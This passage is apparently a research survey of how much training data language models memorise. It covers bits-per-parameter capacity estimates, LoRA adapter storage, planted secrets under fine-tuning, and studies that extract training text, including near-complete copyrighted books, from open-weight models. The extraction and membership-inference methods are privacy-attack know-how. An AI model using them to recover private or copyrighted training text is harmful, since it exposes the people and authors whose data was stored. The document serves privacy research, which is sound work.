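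Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with d, the number of values in a pattern. In a transformer, the stored patterns come from the text that the model is currently processing, so this result does not show how much training data a language model can store. The model multiplies each token's representation by one trained matrix to get a pattern to search, known as a key, and by another to get a query. It computes new keys for every new text. Attention can retrieve a telephone number given earlier in the prompt, even if the number was never in the training data.

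The exponential capacity isn't a capacity per weight either. A classical Hopfield network adds all its patterns into one weight matrix, which *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) writes as W = XᵀX, with the patterns as the rows of X. This matrix has the same size however many patterns there are, so they have to share the available weights. A modern Hopfield network keeps X itself, and every new pattern adds d more numbers to it. The theorem describes how many patterns the network can tell apart during recall, and not how many bits fit into a fixed number of weights. (For small networks the guarantee is also modest. In one of the examples that Ramsauer and colleagues give, with patterns of 75 values, it comes to about 11 patterns.)

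The trained matrices that produce the keys and queries are part of the model's weights and can hold information about the training data. But the capacity theorem doesn't measure that information, since it counts only the patterns in X. Ramsauer and colleagues also describe layers whose stored patterns are learned during training and then stay fixed. Those patterns are weights, so such a layer could keep copies of training examples. The attention in an ordinary language model, by contrast, works only on the current text.

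## 2024–2026: counting the bits a language model stores

Researchers can use a language model's predictions to count the bits it stores, even without a formula for its weights. The model gives every text a probability, which a compressor can turn into a code. If the model's code for its training data is shorter than any code could be without knowledge of that data, the weights must store the difference in bits.

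### Measuring memorisation by compression

The codelength of a text x is ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to x. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, produces a message of almost exactly this length, which anyone with the same model can decode. If the model assigns each token of a 64-token passage a probability of one half, the passage takes 64 bits.

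A short codelength doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can also predict a cliché in a text it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore compare two compressors. One has only a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language. The other has both the reference model and the trained model, and uses whichever gives the shorter message. The unintended memorisation of x is the difference between them:

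m(x) = ℓ_ref(x) − min(ℓ_ref(x), ℓ(x)).

If the reference model needs 150 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs 90, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it. If the trained model needs 170 bits, the score is zero. (Strictly, the second compressor needs up to one more bit to identify which model it used.) Unlike mutual information, m(x) describes one text and one set of weights.

### Why random tokens make the count exact

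For ordinary text, the result depends on the reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and each sequence 704 bits. The best possible reference is the uniform distribution, and the sequences share no patterns for a model to learn. Any reduction in codelength below 704 bits therefore comes from storing that particular sequence.

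Luck has little effect on the measurement, because the probability that a model saves k bits or more on a sequence it has never seen is at most 2^(−k), or about one in a million for 20 bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used the same method in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* and checked each of their models on 1,024 unseen sequences. The average saving was below a quarter of a bit per sequence for every model.

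The total saving is also a lower bound on the mutual information. Any code needs at least H(D | W) bits on average to describe the dataset D to someone who has the weights W. The saving is therefore at most I(W; D) = H(D) − H(D | W), apart from the extra bit per sequence for choosing between compressors. Because the distribution of the data is known exactly, all of this information is excess memorisation.

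The mutual information may be much larger than the saving in codelength, because the codelength reflects only what the model's predictions reveal. The saving is therefore more relevant to someone who has access only to the model's outputs, but someone who analyses the weights in another way might learn more.

### The plateau at 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers from scratch on random datasets of increasing size, for a million steps each. A model stores nearly all of a small dataset, so the number of memorised bits at first grows with dataset size. Beyond a certain size, the number levels off, and Morris and colleagues take this plateau as the model's capacity.

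Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 for models trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the space for each parameter thus increased capacity by only 9%. The 2026 conference version, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the rounded figure of 3.6 bits per parameter.

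One of the models had 6.86 million parameters and a capacity of 25.1 million bits, or 3.7 per parameter. That is enough for about 35,700 complete sequences. If the same model were trained on a million sequences and its total stayed at the plateau, it would hold on average 25 of each sequence's 704 bits. (A figure caption in the 2025 preprint gives this model's capacity as 23.9 MB, which would be about 28 bits per parameter. The preprint's own table implies that the unit should be megabits. In bytes, the capacity is about 3.1 MB.)

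These figures measure how much a model stored under a given training procedure, so its true capacity could be higher. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a small model on random sequences, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, doubling the training time added only 2 to 4%.

### Facts and labels

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts, such as "the capital of the USA is Washington D.C.", instead of random tokens. They concluded that language models store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. Their models learned the facts from synthetic biographies, so they also had to learn how the sentences worked, and the 2 bits don't include what they stored for that. The models reached 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact,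 but only 1 bit after 100 exposures.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues reported in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026) that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. This seems incompatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter. Their datasets consist of made-up entities, each linked by three relations to other entities chosen at random. For each dataset, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts, and at that size each additional unit of width allows about 44% more facts.

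But each entity has its own token, and the model's embedding table has a separate row of trained parameters for each token. A dataset of 49,920 facts has 16,640 entities, each with a row of 19 parameters, so the table contains about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the model's total. An entity's three facts carry 14 bits each, or 42 in total, which gives 2.2 bits per parameter in its row. In a larger dataset, a fact carries more bits because there are more entities to choose from, but the rows are also longer. Both grow with the logarithm of the number of entities, so the ratio stays nearly constant. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at their six largest dataset sizes.

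The rest of the network can't hold most of the facts, because it has only 4,617 parameters and storing 700,000 bits there would take about 152 bits per parameter.

Basareh and colleagues blame limited tuning and short training for earlier findings that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts. With more thorough tuning, their networks needed far fewer parameters outside the embedding table. Counting all parameters, however, the networks still stored about 2 bits per parameter, no more than Allen-Zhu and Li's.

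*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter for two-layer transformers that had to learn a random label for each pair of numbers. Only the label counts, because the model receives the pair as input, whereas Morris and colleagues count all 64 tokens of a sequence. This difference can't fully explain the low figure, because Basareh and colleagues also count a single token per fact and found a higher one on nearly the same task. In that experiment, 96 entities and 96 relations formed 9,216 pairs, each with a random answer, and the smallest successful network, with a width of 45, stored about 1.8 bits per parameter. Song and Ye's low figure probably has more to do with their architecture and training than with random labels as such.

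Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise which 15-letter strings belonged to a random set, and estimated that the transformers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. One network had as many parameters as there were strings in its set (15,145), so it stored about 2 bits per string. By Guo and Li's theory, a network that stores 2 bits per string and accepts every member of the set can reject at most three quarters of other strings. Each string carries about 70 bits, so nobody could reconstruct the strings from what the network stored, even though models that recall facts perfectly store the same number of bits per parameter.

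| Source | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, training all weights | Random 64-token sequences | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in synthetic biographies | 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all of them correctly | 2.04–2.19 |
| Guo and Li | Which strings belong to a set | About 2 |
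| Song and Ye | One random label per pair of numbers | 0.785 |

### LoRA adapters

Companies often adapt a trained language model to their own data by freezing its weights and training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which they can share as a separate file. The data may be sensitive, such as clinical notes or customer conversations, so it matters how much an adapter can memorise.

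The most common type of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and training changes only the two thinner ones. The rank is the number of columns in the first and rows in the second. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 2,000 and a rank-16 adapter has 32,000.

Tan and colleagues trained adapters on random sequences and found capacities of 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. On a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40 bits per parameter and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39. Capacity also depended on where the adapter was attached. With about 37,000 parameters each, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and one on the attention layers stored 2.03. Feed-forward layers act directly on the model's representation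 of the current position, while attention works through averages over earlier positions.

Pretraining the frozen model did not increase the adapter's storage capacity. When Tan and colleagues replaced the pretrained model with a network of random weights, the adapter at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the random network couldn't give any token a high probability. Adding a single trainable number that scaled up the network's outputs raised this to 3.23, compared with 2.96 for the pretrained model with the same addition.

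In the experiments with larger models, an adapter stored fewer bits per parameter when it stored a dataset almost completely. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. It stored 98% of the bits in 800 sequences, or 1.0 bits per parameter. The highest possible share is 98.6%, because the probabilities of 800 different sequences can't add up to more than 1, so their average codelength must be at least log₂ 800, or 9.6 bits. When trained on 3,200 sequences, the same adapter stored only 54% of the bits, but the total rose to 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall, which may partly explain why their figures are lower than those of Morris and colleagues.

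With 6,400 sequences, the score fell to zero. Before training, the Qwen model needed 1,068 bits for a random sequence because it expected ordinary language. An adapter has to remove the excess of 364 bits, bringing the codelength down to 704, before it scores anything. The measure therefore gives zero both to an adapter that has learned nothing and to one that has reduced every codelength from 1,068 bits to 705.

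Guo and Li found only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter in their LoRA adapters, and suggested that adapters can make only local adjustments to a model. But they used 10,000 facts every time and never added more to find the point at which the adapters were full. Halving the rank from 4 to 2 halved the number of parameters but reduced the total stored by only about a fifth. The low figures therefore probably reflect how much information the task required rather than the adapters' capacity.

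A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. Tan and colleagues calculate that it could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data at 2 bits per parameter. That is enough for about 2.4 million random ten-digit telephone numbers.

### Planted secrets

Whether an adapter stores a secret also depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on the correct answer to each question. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, using the same kind of adapter and the same data for both.

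The main task was to read a detail from a personnel record in the prompt. Among the 2,000 training questions, the researchers planted others such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers appeared only as the correct answers used in training. Some of these secret answers were random two-digit codes of 6.6 bits each, and others were random eight-digit numbers of 26.4 bits each. Because the set of possible answers is known, the number of stored bits is again exact.

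Both methods reached 100% accuracy on the ordinary questions. Supervised fine-tuning also stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of those in the eight-digit ones. For the eight-digit secrets, repetition made a large difference:

| Appearances in the training set | Bits stored, of 26.4 | Chance of generating a secret with this many bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
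| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

The last column follows from the codelength, since a secret with b bits left to specify has probability 2^(−b). The model was trained on the dataset three times over, so each secret appeared in training three times as often as the first column indicates.

GRPO stored none of the secrets. It rewards only answers that the model generates, and the model never generated a correct eight-digit number. For each of the two-digit secrets that appeared most often, the model gave 1,536 answers, and at most 10 were right. Training on these answers reduced the average codelength only from 9.1 bits to 8.9, still more than the 6.6 bits of a random guess among two-digit codes.

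This doesn't make reinforcement learning safe for all private data. If a secret has only two possible values, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, the model would often guess it correctly, and GRPO could then reward the right answer. Tan and colleagues found that GRPO stores some information about answers the model can already produce. In a separate test on three-digit addition, GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, while supervised fine-tuning stored about 193.

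### A budget for 8 billion parameters

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If the model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.0019 bits per token, or about one bit for every 520 tokens. These figures are extrapolations, because the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters.

The model doesn't have to spread these bits evenly over its 15 billion training documents. If a typical document contains 2,000 bits that a good reference model can't predict, the same capacity could hold 14.4 million documents (about 0.1% of the total) in full and nothing about the rest.

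In real training, some texts take up more bits than others, and the planted secrets show that repetition is one cause. Morris and colleagues also found that, in their models trained on real text, the texts with the rarest words had the most unintended memorisation. Such texts have long codelengths under the reference model, so the trained model can shorten those codelengths more.

We also can't infer from the capacity how many bits a model retains in total. The adapter in the addition test had 2.2 million parameters and, at 2 bits each, could have held 4.4 million bits, but it held only about 193 bits specific to its training examples. Most of what it needed to learn applied equally to other additions.

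Filling the capacity also takes many repetitions. In the run that reached 3.40 bits per parameter, the adapter was trained on each of 4,096 sequences about 32,000 times. According to Song and Ye's fit, the time a model needs to memorise random labels rises exponentially with the share of its capacity they fill, so filling half takes about 85 times as many passes through the data as filling a tenth. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times.

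On real text, Morris and colleagues found that unintended memorisation rises with the size of the dataset until the model's capacity is full, then falls as the model begins to generalise. A model that can't store every text separately reduces its loss more by learning patterns that many texts share, and these don't count as unintended memorisation because the reference model already captures them. Since 15 trillion tokens contain far more information than an 8-billion-parameter model can store, the unintended memorisation of such a model trained on them may be well below 28.8 billion bits.

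The 2025 preprint described the turning point as the start of "grokking", a term for generalisation that comes long after a model has memorised its training data. The word does not appear in the 2026 abstract. Song and Ye's results show that a model needn't fill its capacity before it generalises. Their smaller transformers learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, without memorising the examples first, even when they had more than enough capacity to do so. The outcome depended on whether a model of that size could learn the rule faster than it could memorise an equivalent set of random labels.

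Structure in the data can also let a model hold more facts than expected from its capacity for random data. Basareh and colleagues gave some networks symmetric relations, such as "sibling of", in which each fact implies its reverse. These networks could memorise as many facts with a smaller width. Similarly, a model that has learned English needs fewer bits to store an English sentence than to store random tokens of the same length.

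### Choosing the reference model

Measuring memorisation in real text requires a reference model, and the choice of reference can change the result greatly. Suppose a sentence takes 90 bits to encode under the trained model, 150 under a weak reference and 100 under a strong one. The trained model has memorised 60 bits when compared with the weak reference, but only 10 when compared with the strong one. The 60 bits include some general knowledge of English that the weak reference lacks.

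A very strong reference model can hide memorisation. If a small model would have needed 140 bits to encode a sentence without training on it, and needs 110 afterwards, training has saved 30 bits, but the score is zero against a strong reference that needs only 100.

One solution is to use a reference model of the same size, trained on much more text from the same source. The two models then have similar abilities, and the reference can't use much of its capacity to store any one document. But its training text may include the sentence being measured or copies of it. If both models have memorised a famous poem, the poem counts as general knowledge and its memorisation score is zero, even though either model could reproduce it.

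For the addition test, Tan and colleagues used no reference model. They measured how much fine-tuning shortened the codelengths of the training answers, then subtracted the reduction for 2,000 unseen additions to remove what the adapter had learned about addition in general. The two sets of questions might differ in difficulty, so the researchers repeated the calculation with adapters trained on other additions. For these adapters the difference should have been zero, but it was 22 bits for supervised fine-tuning and 55 for GRPO. Subtracting these differences gives the figures of 193 bits for supervised fine-tuning and 57 for GRPO. Without this correction, GRPO's figure would have been 113 bits.

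Comparing a model's results on training data with its results on unseen examples can estimate total memorisation across many similar records. It can't show how much the model has memorised about one unusual document, because there may be no comparable document outside the training data.

### How much room is left for random facts

Guo and Li argue that the budget left for random facts, once a model has learned grammar and other structured knowledge, is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters. Let K be the random facts and Θ the structured knowledge. If the two are independent, then

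I(W; K) ≤ I(W; Θ, K) − I(W; Θ).

The first term on the right is all the information the weights hold about both, and the second is the information they hold about structure. If the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model hold 28.8 billion bits in total and 90% of those bits describe structure, at most 2.9 billion remain for random facts.

The inequality certainly holds, but the size of the second term is uncertain. Guo and Li support their estimate with theories that link good generalisation to low information in the weights, and with evidence that some networks perform well after heavy compression. But a network can generalise well even when the information in its weights isn't low, so these arguments don't establish how little a particular language model stores.

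They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 synthetic profiles of people. For people who appeared four times in the training data, a model with about 253 million parameters answered correctly only about 40% of the time, and a model with 7.2 million parameters gave false answers about nearly all of them. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger model could have held about 500 million bits, or more than 1,200 per profile. Its errors may therefore be due to too little repetition as well as a lack of space.

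Developers of commercial models often don't publish the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reverses the calculation and estimates a model's size from what it knows. The test has 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a museum was founded. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did not know significantly more than older ones of the same size, although they did much better on reasoning tests.

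This suggests that the number of parameters limits factual knowledge in real models too. But the test covers too few facts to measure bits per parameter. At about 10 bits per answer, all 1,400 answers would contain 14,000 bits, less than a millionth of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. The size estimates also have a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction.

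## 2021–2026: how much training text can be recovered from language models

A language model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which limits the total amount of text it can hold. Researchers can't tell from this limit which texts a model has stored or whether anyone could recover them, so they prompt models and compare the output with the training data.

### Completing a known passage

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of sequences from its training data word for word. Some were rare and sensitive (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*).

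Most later studies use a test called discoverable extraction. The researcher takes a passage from the training data, usually 100 tokens long, and gives the model the first half (the prefix). The model continues by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted if the output matches the second half (the suffix) exactly. This test measures how much of a known passage the model can complete, not how easily someone who doesn't know the passage could find it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues separately defined text that an attacker can extract without the training data.

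Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that extraction increases with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and prompt length. All three relationships are log-linear, so each tenfold increase raises extraction by a roughly constant amount. Unlike the other two factors, prompt length doesn't affect the weights, so if a longer prompt extracts more text, the shorter prompt must have missed some of what the weights held.

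According to Luo and colleagues, researchers have also recovered training text from commercial systems despite their safeguards, including large parts of some books.

### From a probability to a number of tries

Chatbots usually draw tokens at random, so one prompt can give different outputs. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no test with the probability p that the model generates the exact suffix in one try. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. One pass of the model over the known passage gives all the token probabilities, so researchers can measure p without generating any text.

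The chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Getting the suffix at least once with probability q therefore takes

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

tries. For p = 16.2% and q = 95%, that is 2.996/0.177 = 16.9, so 17 tries are enough. The logarithm of 1/p is the suffix's codelength, the number of bits that the model and the prompt together leave unspecified:

| Probability per try | Average number of tries | Tries for a 95% chance | Bits left to specify |
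|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 16.2% | 6 | 17 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 |
| 10⁻²¹ | 10²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 70 |

The 16.2% comes from a passage that Hayes and colleagues tested on Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct next token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged and never returned to the original text. If the correct token had been selected there, every later token would have been the most probable one. The yes-or-no test counts this passage as not extracted, although random sampling would reproduce it in about six tries on average.

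Hayes and colleagues tested extraction on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails' suffixes from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. They also used top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the k most probable ones, here 40. With unlimited tries, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The remaining suffixes could not be extracted this way because each contained at least one token outside the top 40. The choice of test can also change which of two models appears to leak more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but a lower rate for every number of random tries.

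With many tries, a lucky guess could in principle be counted as memorisation. Hayes and colleagues checked for this using 10,000 unseen emails from a spam collection. They found that 4.4% of the Enron suffixes had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because spam differs from office email.

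The number of tries also understates the difficulty if the attacker can't recognise the right answer. A thief can test a credit card number by trying to use it, but someone who wants the next 50 tokens of an unfamiliar novel can't tell which of a thousand different continuations is correct.

### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this method to whole books. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. Half of the 200 were chosen at random. The rest included popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

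For each book, they took a 100-token passage starting every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They split each passage into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token suffix, and counted the suffix as extracted if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1% after the prompt. Given the model and the prompt, specifying an extracted suffix takes at most 10 bits. If a good model that had never seen the book needed 3 bits per token, it would need 150 bits for the same suffix, so on that assumption training must have supplied most of the content. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

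Most of the models had retained very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, retained the most. For random passages from Books3, its extraction rate was only about 0.6%, and most of the 200 books had a coverage below 2%. Yet its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had retained effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Raising the threshold shows how easily the text comes out. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, gives a comparison:

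| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% per try | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

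Size doesn't explain all of these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which have similar numbers of parameters. Newer Llama models usually retained more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Cooper and colleagues had expected popular books to be memorised more because copies and quotations appear elsewhere on the web, and several of the most thoroughly retained books are bestsellers or classics.

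The coverage figures depend on the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, but some books gained little from longer prefixes.

Each test starts from the true preceding text, so high coverage doesn't mean that the model can generate the whole book in one go. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, using only six tokens from the book's first line as a prompt. They used beam search, a decoding method without randomness that keeps several candidate continuations (here eight) and extends the most probable ones. The program added 50 tokens at a time and dropped the oldest text once the context reached 3,000 tokens, after which the model was continuing only its own output. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program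 inserted the next chapter's heading.

The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, although the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The length of a program that prints a text when given the weights is an upper limit on the text's Kolmogorov complexity conditional on those weights. Here the program consisted of about 100 lines of ordinary generation code, the prompt, the chapter headings and a list of corrections. Nearly everything in the book that a reader couldn't have predicted must therefore have been in the weights. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

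### A book-sized share of the budget

A model's weights can hold some books in full even if its capacity averages only 0.0019 bits per training token. This is the average for a model with 8 billion parameters that could hold 28.8 billion bits and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A book of 100,000 tokens, at an assumed 3 bits per token, needs 300,000 bits, or about 0.001% of that capacity. A thousand such books would need about 1%, stored at about 1,600 times the average number of bits per token.

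If the books in Books3 average 100,000 tokens, the whole collection has about 20 billion, and an extraction rate of 0.6% amounts to 120 million tokens. At 3 bits each, these need 360 million bits. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold 252 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, so the extractable text in Books3 would take up about 0.14% of its capacity.

Lack of space can't by itself explain why Llama 3.1 70B retained one novel and not another. Its nominal capacity is enough for 840,000 books of this length, more than four times the number in Books3. But those books shared the weights with trillions of other training tokens, and the model retained some books much more fully than others. A total in bits doesn't show which books those were.

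### Membership without extraction

Morris and colleagues tested models on deduplicated 64-token sequences of web text. When the training set was small, they could extract a large share of the sequences by prompting the model. As the training set grew, the extraction rate for training text fell until it matched the rate for text outside the training set. They concluded that in large deduplicated datasets, successful extraction comes from generalisation.

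This fits the results on books. Deduplication removes the text that models retain best, and a large dataset leaves few bits for each remaining sequence. The rates are also averages, which can hide a few memorised sequences.

Membership inference was easier than extraction in these experiments. It classifies a sequence as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Morris and colleagues scored it with F1, which is 1 for a perfect test and about 0.5 for random guessing. In some cases F1 was 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero.

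A model's weights can hold enough information about a sequence to identify it as training data, but far too little to reproduce it. Suppose the codelengths of unseen sequences average 230 bits, with a standard deviation of 30, and training on a sequence stores 120 bits about it in the weights, lowering its codelength by that amount. A cut-off at 170 bits then lies two standard deviations from both averages and classifies about 98% of sequences correctly. But a typical training sequence still has a codelength of 110 bits, so the model's chance of generating it is 2⁻¹¹⁰.

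Morris and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict the membership score:

score = ½ [1 + 1.34 σ(−0.034 (r − 33.14))],

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and r is the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity. The score is close to 1 for small r and falls towards 0.5 as r grows. It is 0.95 at r = 12, 0.75 at r = 48 and 0.55 at r = 107.

The 2025 preprint inverts the ratio, printing capacity divided by dataset size. With these constants, that would make membership inference harder for a model with more capacity per sequence, the opposite of what the experiments showed. Dataset size divided by capacity matches the direction of the experimental results and reproduces the proportions between the dataset sizes in the preprint's predictions. The abstract of the 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, still describes such scaling laws but doesn't give the formula.

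Morris and colleagues checked the formula on two larger models, choosing dataset sizes for which it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. The measured scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.98, 0.66 and 0.53 for one with about 124 million. The predictions were least accurate at 0.75, where the score changes fastest.

In both models, a score of 0.55 corresponds to about 7 training tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has 1,875 per parameter, for which the formula gives a score of 0.5, no better than chance. This is a long extrapolation, and it applies to the average sequence in a deduplicated dataset, not to passages that the model can recite. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, can recite text from *Harry Potter*, which is enough to establish that the text was in its training data.

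### Matches that aren't memorisation

A model can also produce training text that it never stored, because the text is predictable or the prompt reveals it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot to repeat a sentence. The chatbot repeats training text and new text equally well, so its success is not evidence of memorisation.

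A short prompt can also make a model produce a sentence that it never saw in training. One published method searches for a short prompt that produces a given sentence, and treats success as evidence that the model had memorised the sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and then a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

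They propose comparing every extraction result with the same test on similar text from outside the training data. For the open model OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, they took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predated the end of its data collection and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it had ended. Each test gave the model 50 tokens and used greedy decoding:

| Length of suffix | Training text reproduced | Rate expected for unseen text |
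|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For ten-token suffixes, the match rate for unseen text is 24% of the rate for training text. Predictability alone would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent extraction, although the comparison can't identify which matches. The 0.04% rate for longer suffixes comes from a single match, and that passage turned out to be in the training data after all.

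The comparison also works with probabilities. A training passage counts as memorised if its probability exceeds the fifth-highest among the 5,000 unseen passages, which keeps false positives to about one in a thousand. If another unseen passage is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, its chance of being in the top five of 5,001 is at most 5/5,001. After subtracting this error rate, 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes counted as memorised but only 1.06% of the ten-token ones. The longer suffixes had the lower raw extraction rate because they are harder to reproduce in full, but they are much better evidence of memorisation.

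The guarantee depends on how well the two sets of text match. Wikipedia entries from 2024 could differ from earlier ones in ways that make them easier or harder to predict. The false positive rates also apply to single passages, so testing thousands will still produce some false positives.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues dispute the claim, which they attribute to Morris and colleagues among others, that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that near-copies of supposedly unseen text may have been in the training data, which would make the baseline too high, and that a negative result for one extraction method doesn't apply to another. The 50-token results partly support them, since training text and unseen text can have clearly different extraction rates even in a large model trained on a very large dataset. Both groups accept that a match is meaningful only in comparison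 with unseen text.

For books, the threshold of 0.1% per try was easily high enough to rule out chance matches. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Llama models on four novels published in 2025, after the models' training. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no suffix reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and well-known quotations.

### Stored text that doesn't come out

Text with a probability far below the 0.1% threshold can still show signs of memorisation, because unseen prose is usually much less probable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B gave to text from four books in Books3 with those it gave to newer books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older works from the newer books, then set the threshold at the probability of the most likely remaining 50-token suffix, which was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on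 the author. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, a little over half of *The Hunger Games* and just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one suffix from the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, exceeded the threshold.

Much of this text is impractical to recover by repeated sampling. With 100,000 tries per passage and a required success rate of 95%, an attacker could recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% allowing up to five token changes in each suffix. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second.

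The gap is smaller when measured in bits. If a model gives a suffix a probability of 10⁻²¹, specifying it takes about 70 more bits. If it would take 150 bits without any memorisation, the weights supply 80 of them, more than half. The passage is still practically impossible to sample, so a count of extracted passages leaves out all 80 bits.

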